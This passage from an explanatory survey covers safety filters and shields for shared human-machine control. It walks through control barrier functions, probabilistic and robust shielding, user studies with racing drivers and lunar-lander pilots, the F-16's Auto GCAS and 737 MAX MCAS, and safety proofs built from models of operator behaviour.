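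The designer has to supply a backup plan that suits the machine. Wang and colleagues could not use stopping as the backup plan on their race track because their constraints included a minimum speed of 0.1 m/s. Their plan instead slowed the vehicle almost to that speed while steering it away from the edge, and the filter simulated this maneuver five seconds ahead. They combined the simulation with a CBF-style condition so that the filter could adjust a command instead of only accepting or rejecting it.

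The guarantee is as strong as that of the other filters, but the method can be overcautious. If the backup plan is only to brake, the filter will reject a command even when the car could easily steer around the obstacle. The simulation also has to finish before the next command is due.

### Shields for systems with discrete states

A *shield* does the same job for a system with a finite number of states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced shields into reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. In one example, a controller learns to run a 100-litre hot-water tank cheaply. The tank must never overflow or run dry. An open inlet valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and users draw off between 0 and 1. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds.

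They build the shield in four steps.

1. The engineer writes the safety rules as a specification in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the level is always below 100". A program translates the specification into an automaton, which keeps track of anything the rules depend on, such as how long ago the valve moved.
2. The engineer writes a simplified model of the tank, called an abstraction. It must include everything the real tank might do, but it needs no probabilities and can leave out anything irrelevant to safety, such as energy use.
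3. The program combines the two into a game in which the surroundings are an opponent. The tank game has 602 states. The program marks the states that break a rule as lost, then any state from which the opponent can force a loss whatever the controller does, and repeats this until nothing changes. The remaining states form the *winning region*.
4. In each state of the winning region, the shield allows only the actions that lead back into the region whatever the surroundings do next.

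The winning region is a safe set, and the third step essentially calculates V with "yes" or "no" in place of a number. In the tank example, the shield does not let the valve be opened when the level is above 93 litres. An open valve could add 6 litres over the three seconds, which would raise 93 litres to 99 but 94 litres to 100. The shield also keeps the valve open while the tank holds less than 4 litres, since closing it could lower the level by 3.

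A *pre-shield* gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from. A *post-shield* checks the action the agent chooses and replaces it if it is unsafe. A post-shield suits shared autonomy better, because the person can give commands as usual without consulting a list. It also has to stay in place after training, because an agent may never learn to avoid unsafe actions if the shield always replaces them.

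Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a system with one of these shields never breaks the specification as long as its surroundings behave as the abstraction allows. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, meaning it blocks an action only if allowing it could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the abstraction.

### Shields that accept a small risk

In many settings, almost any action carries some risk. If the robot vacuum cleaner has a small chance of rolling into any nearby square, a classical shield may leave the wheelchair with hardly any moves. Researchers have therefore built shields that allow a limited probability of failure.

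*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes a tool for building shields. The user supplies a Markov decision process (MDP) and a safety property, such as "do not reach an unsafe state within 15 steps". A model checker, a program that analyses every possible run of a model, calculates the risk of each action, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. The shield allows the actions whose risk is below a threshold such as 0.05. If no action qualifies, it allows the least risky ones. The tool connects to standard reinforcement learning software, but writing the model can still take considerable effort and expertise.

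However, limiting the risk of each action doesn't limit the risk of the whole run. Suppose a robot has to pass three points. At each of the first two, it can go around safely or take a shortcut that fails 10% of the time. The third has an unavoidable 10% risk of failure. The total risk is 10% with no shortcuts, 19% with one and 27.1% with both. If the permitted total is 20%, a shield that evaluates each shortcut separately will calculate a risk of 19% and allow each one, so the robot can take both and exceed the limit.

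*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) uses a model with this structure to show that a common type of shield, the δ-shield, doesn't guarantee any stated probability of staying safe. A δ-shield blocks an action if it is too much riskier than the safest alternative in the same state, but ignores the risks already taken. In the example, whether the second shortcut is acceptable depends on whether the robot took the first, so the shield needs a memory.

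Even a shield with memory can't always enforce a risk limit without interfering with acceptable agents. Suppose a robot enters the left or right corridor at random, with equal probability, and each corridor offers a safe action and a fatal one that always ends in failure. The permitted risk of failure is 50%. An agent that would choose the fatal action in only one corridor has a risk of exactly 50%, which is acceptable, but an agent that would choose it in both has a risk of 100%. When an agent proposes the fatal action in the left corridor, the shield can't determine what the agent would have done in the right one. Blocking the action may interfere with an acceptable agent, but allowing it in both corridors lets the second kind of agent fail every time.

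Heck and colleagues prove that, for any permitted probability of a safety violation strictly between 0 and 1, there are MDPs in which no shield can both guarantee that limit and leave every acceptable policy unchanged. Classical shields achieve both only because their permitted probability is zero.

Designers therefore have to give up either the safety guarantee or some acceptable policies. An *optimistic* shield counts the risk on the path the robot took and assumes the safest behaviour everywhere else. It never blocks an acceptable policy, but it would allow the fatal action in both corridors. A *pessimistic* shield assumes the worst behaviour elsewhere, which keeps the guarantee but blocks the fatal action in both. A *saturated* shield keeps the guarantee and allows as much as possible, for example by permitting the fatal action only on the left. There are usually many saturated shields,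 so somebody has to choose where the agent may take risks.

Heck and colleagues build shields that approach saturation by adding permissions one at a time from a record of what the agent tried, and checking the total risk after each addition. They also prove that adding permissions during a run can break the guarantee, even if every version of the shield is safe by itself, so their method updates the shield only between runs.

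In one test, a delivery drone was permitted a crash probability of up to 20%, and an agent that ignored safety crashed with probability 24%. The classical shield reduced the crash probability to zero but allowed only 21% of the agent's actions. A δ-shield allowed all of them and left the risk at 24%. A shield built from recorded runs allowed 66% and reduced the risk to 20%. These figures come from small simulated models in which Heck and colleagues knew every probability exactly.

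### When the probabilities are uncertain

Engineers rarely know the probabilities exactly. After 100 moves near the cleaner without a collision, a 95% confidence interval for the wheelchair's collision risk per move still extends to about 3.6%, so a shield that used the observed rate of zero could badly underestimate the risk.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each probability with a range and treats the choice within the range as an opponent's move. The agent starts with a *violation budget* equal to the permitted probability of breaking the rules. Whenever it chooses an action, it also proposes a budget for each possible next state. The shield accepts the choice only if the average of those budgets, weighted by the worst probabilities in the range, does not exceed the current budget.

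In the corridor example, the agent starts with a budget of 0.5. It can request 1 on the left and 0 on the right, which averages 0.5 if both directions are equally likely. If the probability of going left could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, the worst-case average is 0.6, so the shield rejects the request. The agent can then request at most 0.83 on the left, because 0.6 × 0.83 ≈ 0.5.

They prove that every policy the shield allows is safe. They also prove that the shield allows every safe policy if its calculations are exact and the safety model loses no relevant detail. This is consistent with the theorem of Heck and colleagues because the agent here supplies extra information. By dividing its budget in advance, it commits to how much risk it would take in the corridor it doesn't enter. A human operator is unlikely to do that, so under shared autonomy a program would have to divide the budget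 for the operator, and that division would determine which of the operator's commands the shield accepts later.

When the ranges come from samples, the guarantee holds only with the confidence of those ranges, which was 95% in the experiments. The tests used three simulated environments, including a version of Pacman. With small or moderate numbers of samples, shields built from plain estimates often missed the required safety level, while the robust shields met it. With too few samples, the ranges were sometimes so wide that no robust shield could be built. Each evaluation covered only 15 episodes and three random seeds, so the case for the robust shields depends much more on the proofs than on the measured success rates. Other researchers learn the risk estimates directly, without a model, as Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) do for a simulated driver in *Safe Reinforcement Learning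 via Probabilistic Option Shielding*. This approach again leaves open what a learned filter can guarantee.

### What has to be true for the proof to hold

The machine must start inside the safe set. In the braking example, full braking keeps h constant and every other command lowers it, so a car that starts with h = −1 will hit the obstacle whatever the filter does.

The model must also be accurate, or at least conservative enough. Suppose the designer allows for wet roads by assuming a braking rate of 4 m/s² instead of 5. The stopping distance becomes 12.5 m, the starting margin falls from 4 m to 1.5 m, and the last-resort filter rejects the driver's first +2. The guarantee now covers wet roads, but the filter also restricts the driver on dry roads, where this intervention is unnecessary.

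The filter also needs an accurate estimate of the state. A driver who keeps pushing against the last-resort filter ends up about 2 cm from the obstacle, so a sensor that overstates the distance by 10 cm is enough to cause a collision. *Physical AI* (2026) lists fresh state estimates with justified error bounds among the requirements for a working filter, along with corrective actions the machine can carry out and a fallback for when the optimisation fails. Hsu and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to track every state consistent with the sensor readings and accept only commands that are safe for all of them. If the distance reading could be off by half a metre, the filter has to treat 14 m as 13.5 m.

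Finally, the filter must have enough control over the machine. The brakes must respond in time, and nobody must be able to bypass the filter. If a driver can overpower the steering motor, the proof no longer covers every command. This conflicts with the common wish to let a person override the software in an emergency. An emergency stop that bypasses the filter preserves the guarantee only if stopping is safe from every state in the safe set. Stopping is often safe for a wheelchair, but a drone that cuts its motors falls.

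## How do people fare when a safety filter can change their commands?

A safety proof can cover every command a driver might give without accounting for how the driver reacts when a filter changes one. Lane-keeping systems reduce lane departures, but they can make a car bounce between lane markings, and Oh and colleagues note that some drivers turn them off for this reason. Drivers can also rely on a filter so heavily that their own skill suffers.

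### A co-pilot for a racing car

The racing study tested for both problems in Assetto Corsa, a realistic simulator whose equations of motion the researchers did not know. An ordinary CBF filter needs such equations to predict the next state for each candidate command. Oh and colleagues instead use a function Q(x, u), which is like the safety value V(x) except that the car must take action u first. The highest Q in a state therefore equals V(x). The safety margin here is the distance to the track edge or the nearest opponent, whichever is smaller.

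If the driver's command is u_h, the filter executes the command u closest to u_h that satisfies

Q(x, u) ≥ γ·V(x), with 0 ≤ γ < 1.

Inside the safe set, this is the same as the CBF condition, with γ = 1 − α. In the earlier braking example, V was 4 metres. With γ = 0.7, the value used in the study, a command needs a Q of at least 2.8. The driver's request for +2 m/s² has a Q of 2.59, so the filter reduces it to about +0.97 m/s².

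The fallback policy's action has a Q equal to V(x), so at least one command is always allowed inside the safe set. Every allowed command has a Q of at least zero, which keeps the car in the safe set.

The proof applies to the exact Q and V, but the filter that people drove with used a neural network trained on 12.8 million steps of driving over more than three weeks. To give the network enough experience of danger, the training program got the car up to speed and then steered it into danger, sometimes at full throttle to imitate late braking. The filter still gave unsatisfactory results when it searched all possible commands and relied on the network's estimates alone. The final version considers only 2,000 commands on the straight line between the driver's command and the fallback policy's, so it may miss the allowed command nearest to the driver's. The evidence for its safety comes from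 experiments rather than a proof. Oh and colleagues acknowledge this and leave certifying the network to other methods.

### What the drivers did and felt

Eighty-three people, mostly drivers without racing experience, drove a simulated BMW around the Silverstone circuit with one slower opponent. The researchers divided them into three groups with similar experience. Twenty-nine people had the new filter, 29 had a last-resort filter that used the same network, and 25 had no help. Everyone drove for five minutes unaided, then ten minutes with whatever help their group received, then another five minutes unaided. Before the middle session, the researchers told everyone only that they might get help from an AI, so that merely believing they had an assistant would affect every group. When a filter changed a command, arrows on the screen showed the direction and size of the change.

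The new filter was active for 30.3% of the session, compared with 19.7% for the last-resort filter, but it made smaller changes to commands. The average change was 0.184 with the new filter and 0.305 with the last-resort filter, on a scale where steering, throttle and brake each run from −1 to 1.

| Measure | New filter compared with no help | New filter compared with last-resort filter |
|---|---|---|
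| All failures per minute | Significantly fewer | No significant difference |
| Leaving the track | Significantly less often | No significant difference |
| Collisions | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Confidence in driving safely | Significantly higher | No significant difference |
| Feeling of control | No significant difference | Significantly stronger |
| Feeling of smoothness | No significant difference | Significantly better |
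| Satisfaction | Significantly higher | Significantly higher |

The study gives good evidence that the filter kept novices on the track, with failures falling almost to zero. It also shows two filters with the same information and similar safety records can feel very different to drive with. Under the last-resort filter, people's sense of control fell between the first and second sessions.

Oh and colleagues go further and conclude that their filter does not compromise the driver's control at all. This is harder to establish, because the unaided drivers gave the highest average ratings for both control and smoothness, and a study with 25 to 29 people per group could easily miss a modest reduction in control.

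The collision result arose partly because the researchers treated opponents as part of the surroundings during training. A worst-case guarantee requires treating them as adversaries that could always swerve into the driver's car. The filter would then never let anyone overtake, so racing requires some risk of collision that the filter can't remove.

The study also bears on *automation surprise*, when a machine does something its operator did not expect and cannot readily explain. Participants rated the last-resort filter significantly less predictable than the unaided group rated its non-existent assistant. This is only weak evidence, because answers to the two questions meant to measure predictability were barely consistent with each other. The ratings of control and smoothness are more reliable.

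The designer can adjust how the filter feels by changing γ. In a separate test, a trained driving program replaced the human drivers and raced with ten values of γ between 0 and 0.9. Higher values made the ride smoother but changed the commands more. A value of 0.7 gave the best balance when the researchers weighted the measures equally, though another designer might weight them differently. In theory, every setting would be equally safe if Q and V were exact.

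### Do people learn from a filter or come to depend on it?

The last unaided session tested for *over-reliance*, in which people trust a system so much that they stop developing or using their own skill. Drivers who never had help got faster from session to session. Both groups with filters were fastest while the filter was on, then slowed down without it and ended slightly slower than the unaided group. None of these differences was statistically significant, but Oh and colleagues treat them as a warning and suggest adding earlier cues that coach the driver before the filter has to act.

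An earlier experiment suggested the opposite. In *Operation and Imitation under Safety-Aware Shared Control* (Broad, Murphey and Argall, 2019), 20 people flew a version of Lunar Lander in which they had to keep the craft stable and steer it across a boundary. One environment was open, one had moving obstacles and one had a narrow passage. The assistant had no information about where the person wanted to go. When the craft came too close to an obstacle, a safety controller took over. Otherwise, the assistant let the person's command through if it was within 90 degrees of the safety controller's command, and blocked it if it wasn't.

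Participants completed 96.0% of their attempts with the safety controller's help and 38.5% without it. The controller relied on a learned model and on penalties, and the researchers chose the distance at which it took over by trial and error, so the 96.0% completion rate is not formally guaranteed. In the open environment, successful flights took an average of 27.0 seconds with help and 15.5 seconds without it, but with help the craft was moving more slowly and was closer to upright at the end.

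Half of the participants flew unaided first and the other half flew with help first. Broad and colleagues compared the two groups' unaided flights.

| Environment | Unaided success, no earlier practice | Unaided success after practice with help |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 67% | 77% |
| Moving obstacles | 35% | 44% |
| Narrow passage | 0% | 18% |

Only the difference in the narrow passage was statistically significant. Broad and colleagues conclude that people keep some of the skill they acquire under assistance. However, those who had help first had already made ten attempts in each environment, while the others had no practice, so the gain may come from practice of any kind. The comparison in the racing study is fairer because all three groups drove for the same amount of time, but it showed only a trend.

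Even if assisted practice teaches people more slowly, it may be the right choice when a mistake could hurt them. Broad and colleagues give the example of someone learning to balance in an exoskeleton, a powered frame worn on the body. That person cannot safely keep falling over until they improve.

### Filtering a blended command

In both experiments, the filter acted on a person's command. Under blending, the command already contains the agent's contribution, and the average of two safe commands can be unsafe, as in the example of the wheelchair and the pillar. In *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*, Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026) put a filter after the blend.

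The system controls a robot arm with seven joints. The operator and the agent each propose a position and orientation for the hand, and the program averages them, giving the agent less weight when the two proposals are far apart. It then calculates the joint angles that will put the hand there, which is called inverse kinematics (IK). BarrierIK adds the safety condition at this stage, so it can protect the whole arm, including an elbow that might hit a shelf while the hand is clear of it.

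For each obstacle, let h be the distance to the nearest part of the arm minus a safety margin. If θ stands for the joint angles and Δθ for their change in one step, the condition is

∇h(θ)·Δθ + γh + βh³ ≥ 0,

where the first term is the predicted change in h, and γ and β are positive constants. For example, if γ is 0.2, β is negligible and the arm has 5 cm to spare, it may give up at most 1 cm in the next step. Among the joint angles that meet this condition, the program looks for those that best follow the blended command and keep the movement smooth.

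The prediction assumes that h changes linearly during each step, and the solver meets the condition only approximately. These approximations had a visible effect in simulation. Guler and colleagues had the arm follow a path through the openings of a shelf, and they deliberately made the path cut slightly into the frame. Over 40 runs, the arm averaged 44.1 collisions per run when it ignored obstacles, 19.3 when it was penalized for coming near them, and 16.8 with BarrierIK. In a scene with moving obstacles, BarrierIK averaged 2.05 collisions and the penalty method 1.55. The contacts under BarrierIK were shorter and shallower, but with almost 17 collisions per run in the shelf test, it falls far short of a worst-case guarantee. It also moved the joints more jerkily than the penalty method did.

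Ten people then used the arm in virtual reality to put three cubes in a basket among obstacles. Each tried all three methods, with and without blending. Blending tended to cause more collisions when the program had no safety condition after the blend, and BarrierIK brought the number back down. BarrierIK without blending, which gave the operator full control of the hand's target, had the fewest collisions. Participants succeeded in about 80% of trials with most combinations.

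Some participants preferred to control the arm without blending or obstacle avoidance, and others preferred blending with BarrierIK. This is weak evidence for any general preference, because there were only ten participants and the differences in reported workload were not statistically significant. But it suggests that some operators will give up protection to have a machine do exactly what they tell it.

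### When the assistant is at fault

All these filters guard mainly against the operator's mistakes or a bad combination of two commands. The assistant can also be faulty, and if it adjusts its help to the operator's condition, the fault can get worse by itself.

Some systems measure how hard a pilot is working and use the result to decide how much help to allow. Uzun and Yildiz (2026), in *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, define workload as

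w = y² + (dy/dt)²,

where y is the pilot's control input. A pilot who makes large or rapid movements therefore has a high workload. The problem is that the assistant affects this number. Suppose a rule allows any assistance that keeps workload within 20% of its recent level. A faulty assistant pushes the aircraft off course, the pilot works harder to correct it, and the workload rises from 1 to 1.2. The rule now treats 1.2 as normal and permits 1.44, and after that 1.73. At no point does the assistant break the rule.

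The remedy is to compute the limits on acceptable workload from an *operator-only baseline*, a simulation of the pilot and aircraft without assistance that starts when the assistant switches on. In the example, the upper limit would stay at 1.2 as long as the unaided pilot's workload would have stayed at 1. A second condition keeps the real aircraft's state close to the simulated one.

The filter then executes the assistant's command if it meets these conditions, and otherwise the nearest command that does. Uzun and Yildiz prove that an assistance command of zero is always allowed, so the filter can always fall back on leaving the pilot in sole control.

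The method was tested on a simulated F-16 that had to follow a changing pitch angle. The table shows how tracking error changed compared with the pilot flying alone.

| Assistant's behaviour | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Working properly | −30.2% | −12.9% |
| Drifting steadily | +13.8% | +0.9% |
| Stuck at one value | +7.5% | −0.5% |
| Pushing the wrong way | +61.9% | +11.1% |
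| Overreacting by a factor of 35 | +76.7% | −13.3% |

The filter contained every fault, but it lost more than half the benefit of a working assistant because it stayed close to what the pilot would have done alone.

The pilot in these tests was an equation with three parameters, and the baseline used the same equation. The baseline would be somewhat wrong for a real person, and the proof does not cover that case. The proof also assumes that the pilot can keep the aircraft stable without help.

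### The F-16's last-second rescue

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) exists largely to protect pilots who lose consciousness. Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), published by the Air Force Research Laboratory. A warning is little use to pilots who have passed out because a hard turn drained the blood from their brain, or who are too disoriented to know which way is up.

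When a crash is imminent, Auto GCAS rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and then returns control to the pilot. Shapiro reports in *Point of Recovery* that in 2016 the system rescued an unconscious student pilot who was less than four seconds from hitting the ground.

The hard part was deciding when the system should act. Earlier systems used height above the ground, but in 1.5 seconds a jet loses 300 metres if it is descending at 200 metres per second and only 30 metres at 20 metres per second. The developers therefore used time instead. Test pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up when they reached their own limit, and rated how anxious they had been. These flights led to the rule, reported by Koltai, Ho and colleagues in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, that the system acts when the pilot has 1.5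 seconds left to avoid the ground.

This margin is meant to prevent *nuisance activations*, in which the system takes over although the pilot has the situation under control. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots and found that avoiding false alarms contributed most to their trust. Pilots told Koltai and colleagues that the system does not act sooner than they would. These are the opinions of people who helped test the system, and they do not measure how often false activations occur in service.

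Under its design rules, the system must first do no harm, then stay out of the pilot's way, and only then prevent collisions. A worst-case guarantee would put preventing collisions first. The developers accepted that the system would not stop every crash, but they expect it to prevent about 98% of the kind that happened in the past.

Shapiro reports 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 test flights without a failure. If these recoveries were independent and typical of real emergencies, the failure rate would be below about 0.18% with 95% confidence. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* page credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots in service since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* page counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots.

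Auto GCAS is a last-resort filter. Pilots have generally accepted it, even though it acts late and abruptly, which the racing drivers disliked in their filter. One likely reason is that pilots rarely notice it. The racing filter took over for a fifth of the session, whereas Auto GCAS waits until a pilot in control would already have pulled up. Its intervention is also less surprising because pilots learn the manoeuvre in training and two arrowheads on the display move together as the moment approaches.

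Those arrowheads might encourage over-reliance, though. Lyons and colleagues worry that pilots could use them to judge how low they can safely fly and take risks they would not have taken before. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017) found that pilots generally trusted the system appropriately, but that the display could change how they fly on operations.

### The 737 MAX

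The Boeing 737 MAX's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) could push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. It read only one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings set it off soon after take-off. The pilots kept pulling the nose up, and MCAS kept pushing it down. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died. Uzun and Yildiz attribute the failures to the combination of faulty sensor data and a fixed assignment of control authority, under which the system's power to act did not diminish as the pilots fought it.

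Auto GCAS could also receive bad data, since it depends on a position estimate and a map, but an unnecessary climb usually does little harm, and the F-16 pilot regains control within seconds. When MCAS wrongly pushes an aircraft towards the ground just after take-off, the pilots lose height they need to recover, and they lose more with each repetition. A filter's proof normally assumes that the fallback policy leads away from danger, but the MCAS fallback led towards danger when a sensor reading was false.

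The operator-only baseline could limit how far automation pulls an aircraft from the path its pilots intended, but the filter needs accurate sensors to enforce that limit because it compares the baseline with the aircraft's measured state. Uzun and Yildiz simulated faults in the assistant's commands and left the sensors accurate, so their simulations don't test the kind of sensor failure that triggered MCAS.

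The right fallback also depends on the person's condition. Handing control back would have helped the 737 MAX pilots, who were awake and pulling against the system, but it would have killed the unconscious F-16 student. Auto GCAS doesn't need to detect whether its pilot is conscious, because it waits until almost any conscious pilot would have acted. A wheelchair or a car in traffic can't always wait that long, so its designers may need to predict what the operator will do.

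## Can a system be proved safe by modelling how its operator behaves?

A filter with a worst-case guarantee has to allow for every command an operator could give, including many that no real operator would. The guarantee also covers only what won't happen. A filter can stop the wheelchair from hitting the cleaner, but if the user steers at random, nobody can promise that the chair will reach the exit. To show that it will probably get there safely, the designer needs a description of how the user steers.

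*Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control*, by Murat Cubuktepe and colleagues, continues the wheelchair work of Jansen and colleagues. It proves safety from a model of how the operator behaves.

### From recorded commands to a guarantee

The designer first models the task as a Markov decision process (MDP). In the wheelchair's MDP, the chair goes where the user points it with probability 0.7 and drifts to each side with probability 0.15.

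Next, volunteers steer a simulated chair, and a program applies *inverse reinforcement learning* to their commands. This technique infers people's priorities from their behaviour, such as how much they care about getting close to the exit compared with keeping away from the cleaner. Like goal-prediction programs, the program then assumes that people usually choose the action that better fits their priorities. This gives a probability for every action in every state, including states no volunteer visited.

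The designer also writes a specification in temporal logic and sets the minimum probability that the system must satisfy it. For the wheelchair, the specification is "do not crash before reaching the exit" and the minimum probability is 0.7.

If the operator's policy does not meet the requirement, the program searches for the closest policy that does. Let σ_h(s, a) be the probability that the operator chooses action a in state s, and σ(s, a) the probability that the combined system does. The program minimises δ, the largest difference between these two probabilities over all states and actions.

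Searching over σ directly is hard, because the chance of success depends on products of choices made at successive steps. The program therefore searches over x(s, a), the expected number of times the system takes action a in state s. The chance of success is a plain sum of these numbers, each multiplied by a known probability. If X(s) is the total of x(s, a) over all actions, then σ(s, a) = x(s, a)/X(s), and the limit on the difference becomes

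|x(s, a) − σ_h(s, a)·X(s)| ≤ δ·X(s).

For any fixed δ, this is a convex problem that standard software solves quickly. The program first tests δ = 0.5. If a solution exists, it tests a smaller value, and otherwise it tests a larger one, halving the remaining interval each time. Ten rounds determine δ to within 0.001.

Finally, the designer works out the agent's policy σ_a from the blending rule

σ = b·σ_h + (1 − b)·σ_a.

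This rule mixes the probabilities of actions rather than the actions themselves. With b = 0.5, the chair in effect follows the operator or the agent with equal probability, so it never averages a left turn and a right turn into going straight ahead. The calculation also covers the whole journey, so it includes the risk of switching back and forth between two plans.

### A worked example

Both wheelchair papers contain an MDP small enough to solve by hand. The system makes two decisions in a row, each between a riskier and a safer action. The riskier action goes wrong with probability 0.6 and the safer one with probability 0.4. The system reaches the bad state only if both decisions go wrong. If p and q are the chances of choosing the riskier action at the first and second decision, the chance of reaching the bad state is

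(0.4 + 0.2p)(0.4 + 0.2q).

The specification allows a probability of at most 0.21 of reaching the bad state. (The later paper misprints this as "at least".) An operator who chooses at random has p = q = 0.5 and reaches the bad state with probability 0.25, which is too high.

The smallest change lowers p and q equally. A δ of 0.5 is enough, since p = q = 0 gives 0.16. A δ of 0.25 is also enough, giving 0.2025, but 0.125 gives 0.226 and fails. Further rounds of the search converge on δ ≈ 0.21, or p = q ≈ 0.29.

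If b is 0.5, the agent must choose the riskier action about 8% of the time, because 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.29. If b is 0.58, the agent must choose the safer action practically every time. No agent can bring the risk down to 0.21 if b is any higher. The optimisation doesn't include b, so the designer has to check separately that the chosen weight is low enough.

The same arithmetic shows how much influence the operator gains from being predictable.

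| Assumption about how often the operator takes the riskier action | Largest possible weight b |
|---|---|
| Half the time | 0.58 |
| At most 80% of the time | 0.36 |
| None | 0.29 |

The last row is a worst-case guarantee. It holds even for an operator who always takes the riskier action, but it gives every operator half the influence they would have under the first assumption.

### The wheelchair and the drone

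Five people steered the simulated wheelchair, and Cubuktepe and colleagues report one participant's results in detail. The main test used an 8 × 8 grid with one moving obstacle, which gives 2,304 states. The participant's fitted policy reached the exit safely with probability 0.546. The closest policy that raised this to 0.7 changed the probability of any action by at most 0.03, so an action the participant chose 40% of the time would still be chosen 37% to 43% of the time. Such small changes are enough because they add up over many steps. An earlier method by the same group needed changes of up to 0.15. On a 20 × 20 grid with 40,000 states, the new method took 28 minutes.

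Three other people flew a simulated surveillance drone, which had to visit three regions in turn while avoiding enemy aircraft and restricted zones. The policy fitted to their behaviour failed with probability 0.496. Raising the chance of success to 0.7 required changing the policy by at most 0.04, and raising it to 0.9 required at most 0.09. When the drone also had to reach the next region within an expected 20 time steps, the change needed for 0.9 rose to 0.60, so a strict specification leaves the operator with little control in some states.

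These success probabilities are calculations on the model. They don't show how the volunteers would have fared with the assistance switched on.

The fit also needs a lot of data. Cubuktepe and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true value. To estimate the operator's chance of success to within 0.05 with 99% confidence, the standard form of the inequality requires

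n = ln(2/0.01)/(2 × 0.05²) ≈ 1,060

demonstrations. Halving the error to 0.025 would take about 4,240. The inequality assumes independent samples, but one person's successive commands usually depend on each other, so the real number may be higher. Each participant also gets their own fitted policy, so a new user would have to supply new data.

Recordings of ordinary driving contain few of the dangerous moments that matter most. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* therefore uses a simulated driver, a program built on a psychological model of how people perceive, remember and decide. A learning algorithm presents the simulated driver with sequences of situations, including rare ones, and summarises its responses in an automaton with 13 states and 52 transitions. A second program then builds a controller by treating the driver as an opponent in a game, as in the construction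 of a shield, except that this opponent can make only the moves in the automaton. The controller does not intervene when the gap to the car in front is comfortable, gives a hint when the gap shrinks and brakes when it becomes critical.

The proof covers only the automaton, which simplifies a program that is itself a simplified model of a driver. The method can find mistakes by running the controller with the full simulated driver and feeding any failures back to the learning algorithm. The case study did not yet use this step, and there is no proof that the repeated corrections would ever end.

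### Operators who change their behaviour

Cubuktepe and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the operator doesn't adapt to the assistance. Their method is sensitive to this assumption because the closest acceptable policy uses up all the risk the specification allows. Suppose b is 0.5 in the small example, and the assistance makes the operator careless, so that they take the riskier action 80% of the time. The agent still takes it 8% of the time, so together they take it 44% of the time, and the chance of reaching the bad state rises to 0.24.

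One test changed the drone operator's fitted policy by up to 0.5 and then computed a new solution. With a requirement of 0.7, the new solution was still within 0.04 of the altered policy. But it differed from the original solution by up to 0.51, which suggests that an agent designed for the old operator could be a poor fit for the new one. The test shows that a designer can recompute the agent after the operator changes, but it doesn't measure the risk of keeping the old agent.

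People change how they behave, sometimes within minutes. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017) asked 51 people to clear two bottles off a table with a robot arm. Each person chose which bottle to take first, and the researchers then made the other bottle the better choice. In one group, the arm steered towards the better bottle unless the person seemed unwilling to follow, and 12 of the 16 people switched bottles in at least one of three attempts. In another group, the arm helped people reach the bottle they wanted, and only two of 17 switched. A model of operator behaviour fitted to the second group would have predicted the first group's behaviour badly.

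Nikolaidis and colleagues include this adaptation in their model. They define a person's *adaptability* as the probability that the person will switch to the robot's goal when the two disagree, and the robot estimates it from the person's responses. If the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 are equally likely at first, the average falls from 0.5 to 0.25 after the person clearly sticks to their own goal once. People trusted this robot more than one that headed for the better bottle regardless of their commands. However, the robot maximises reward and has no safety guarantee.

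Drivers' behaviour also changes over weeks. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports two month-long studies by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, and MIT. In the first, 29 people drove a Volvo that could steer and control its speed under supervision. They ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with the system on than with it off. In the second, 14 people drove a Tesla that reminded them to keep their hands on the wheel. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first reminders rose by 26%, while the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%. The drivers had learned how long they could look away and how to respond in time, so a model of their behaviour fitted in the first week would have been out of date by the fourth.

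A program can keep updating its model of the operator while it runs. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) allows the operator's policy to change over time and adjusts the robot's help to the latest estimate of that policy. *Learning When to Adapt* (2026) applies a similar idea to a robot moving through crowds, which starts from a fixed, cautious policy and departs from it according to how strongly nearby pedestrians seem to react. The evidence for that robot's safety comes from experiments. Any such estimate lags behind a sudden change in behaviour, so a safety proof would also need a limit on how fast people's behaviour can change.

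### Assuming only that people will brake

Inala, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding*, assume much less about people. Their robot car shares the road with a human driver who does not operate it, though the same reasoning could apply to an operator. The designer lists a few evasive actions for the driver. In the experiments, these were braking at least half as hard as the robot while steering up to 18 degrees either way.

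The proof makes three assumptions about the driver. They put avoiding a collision above everything else, they allow for the possibility that the robot will brake, and they take one of the listed actions when they can't otherwise be sure of staying safe. At other times they may do anything they believe to be safe.

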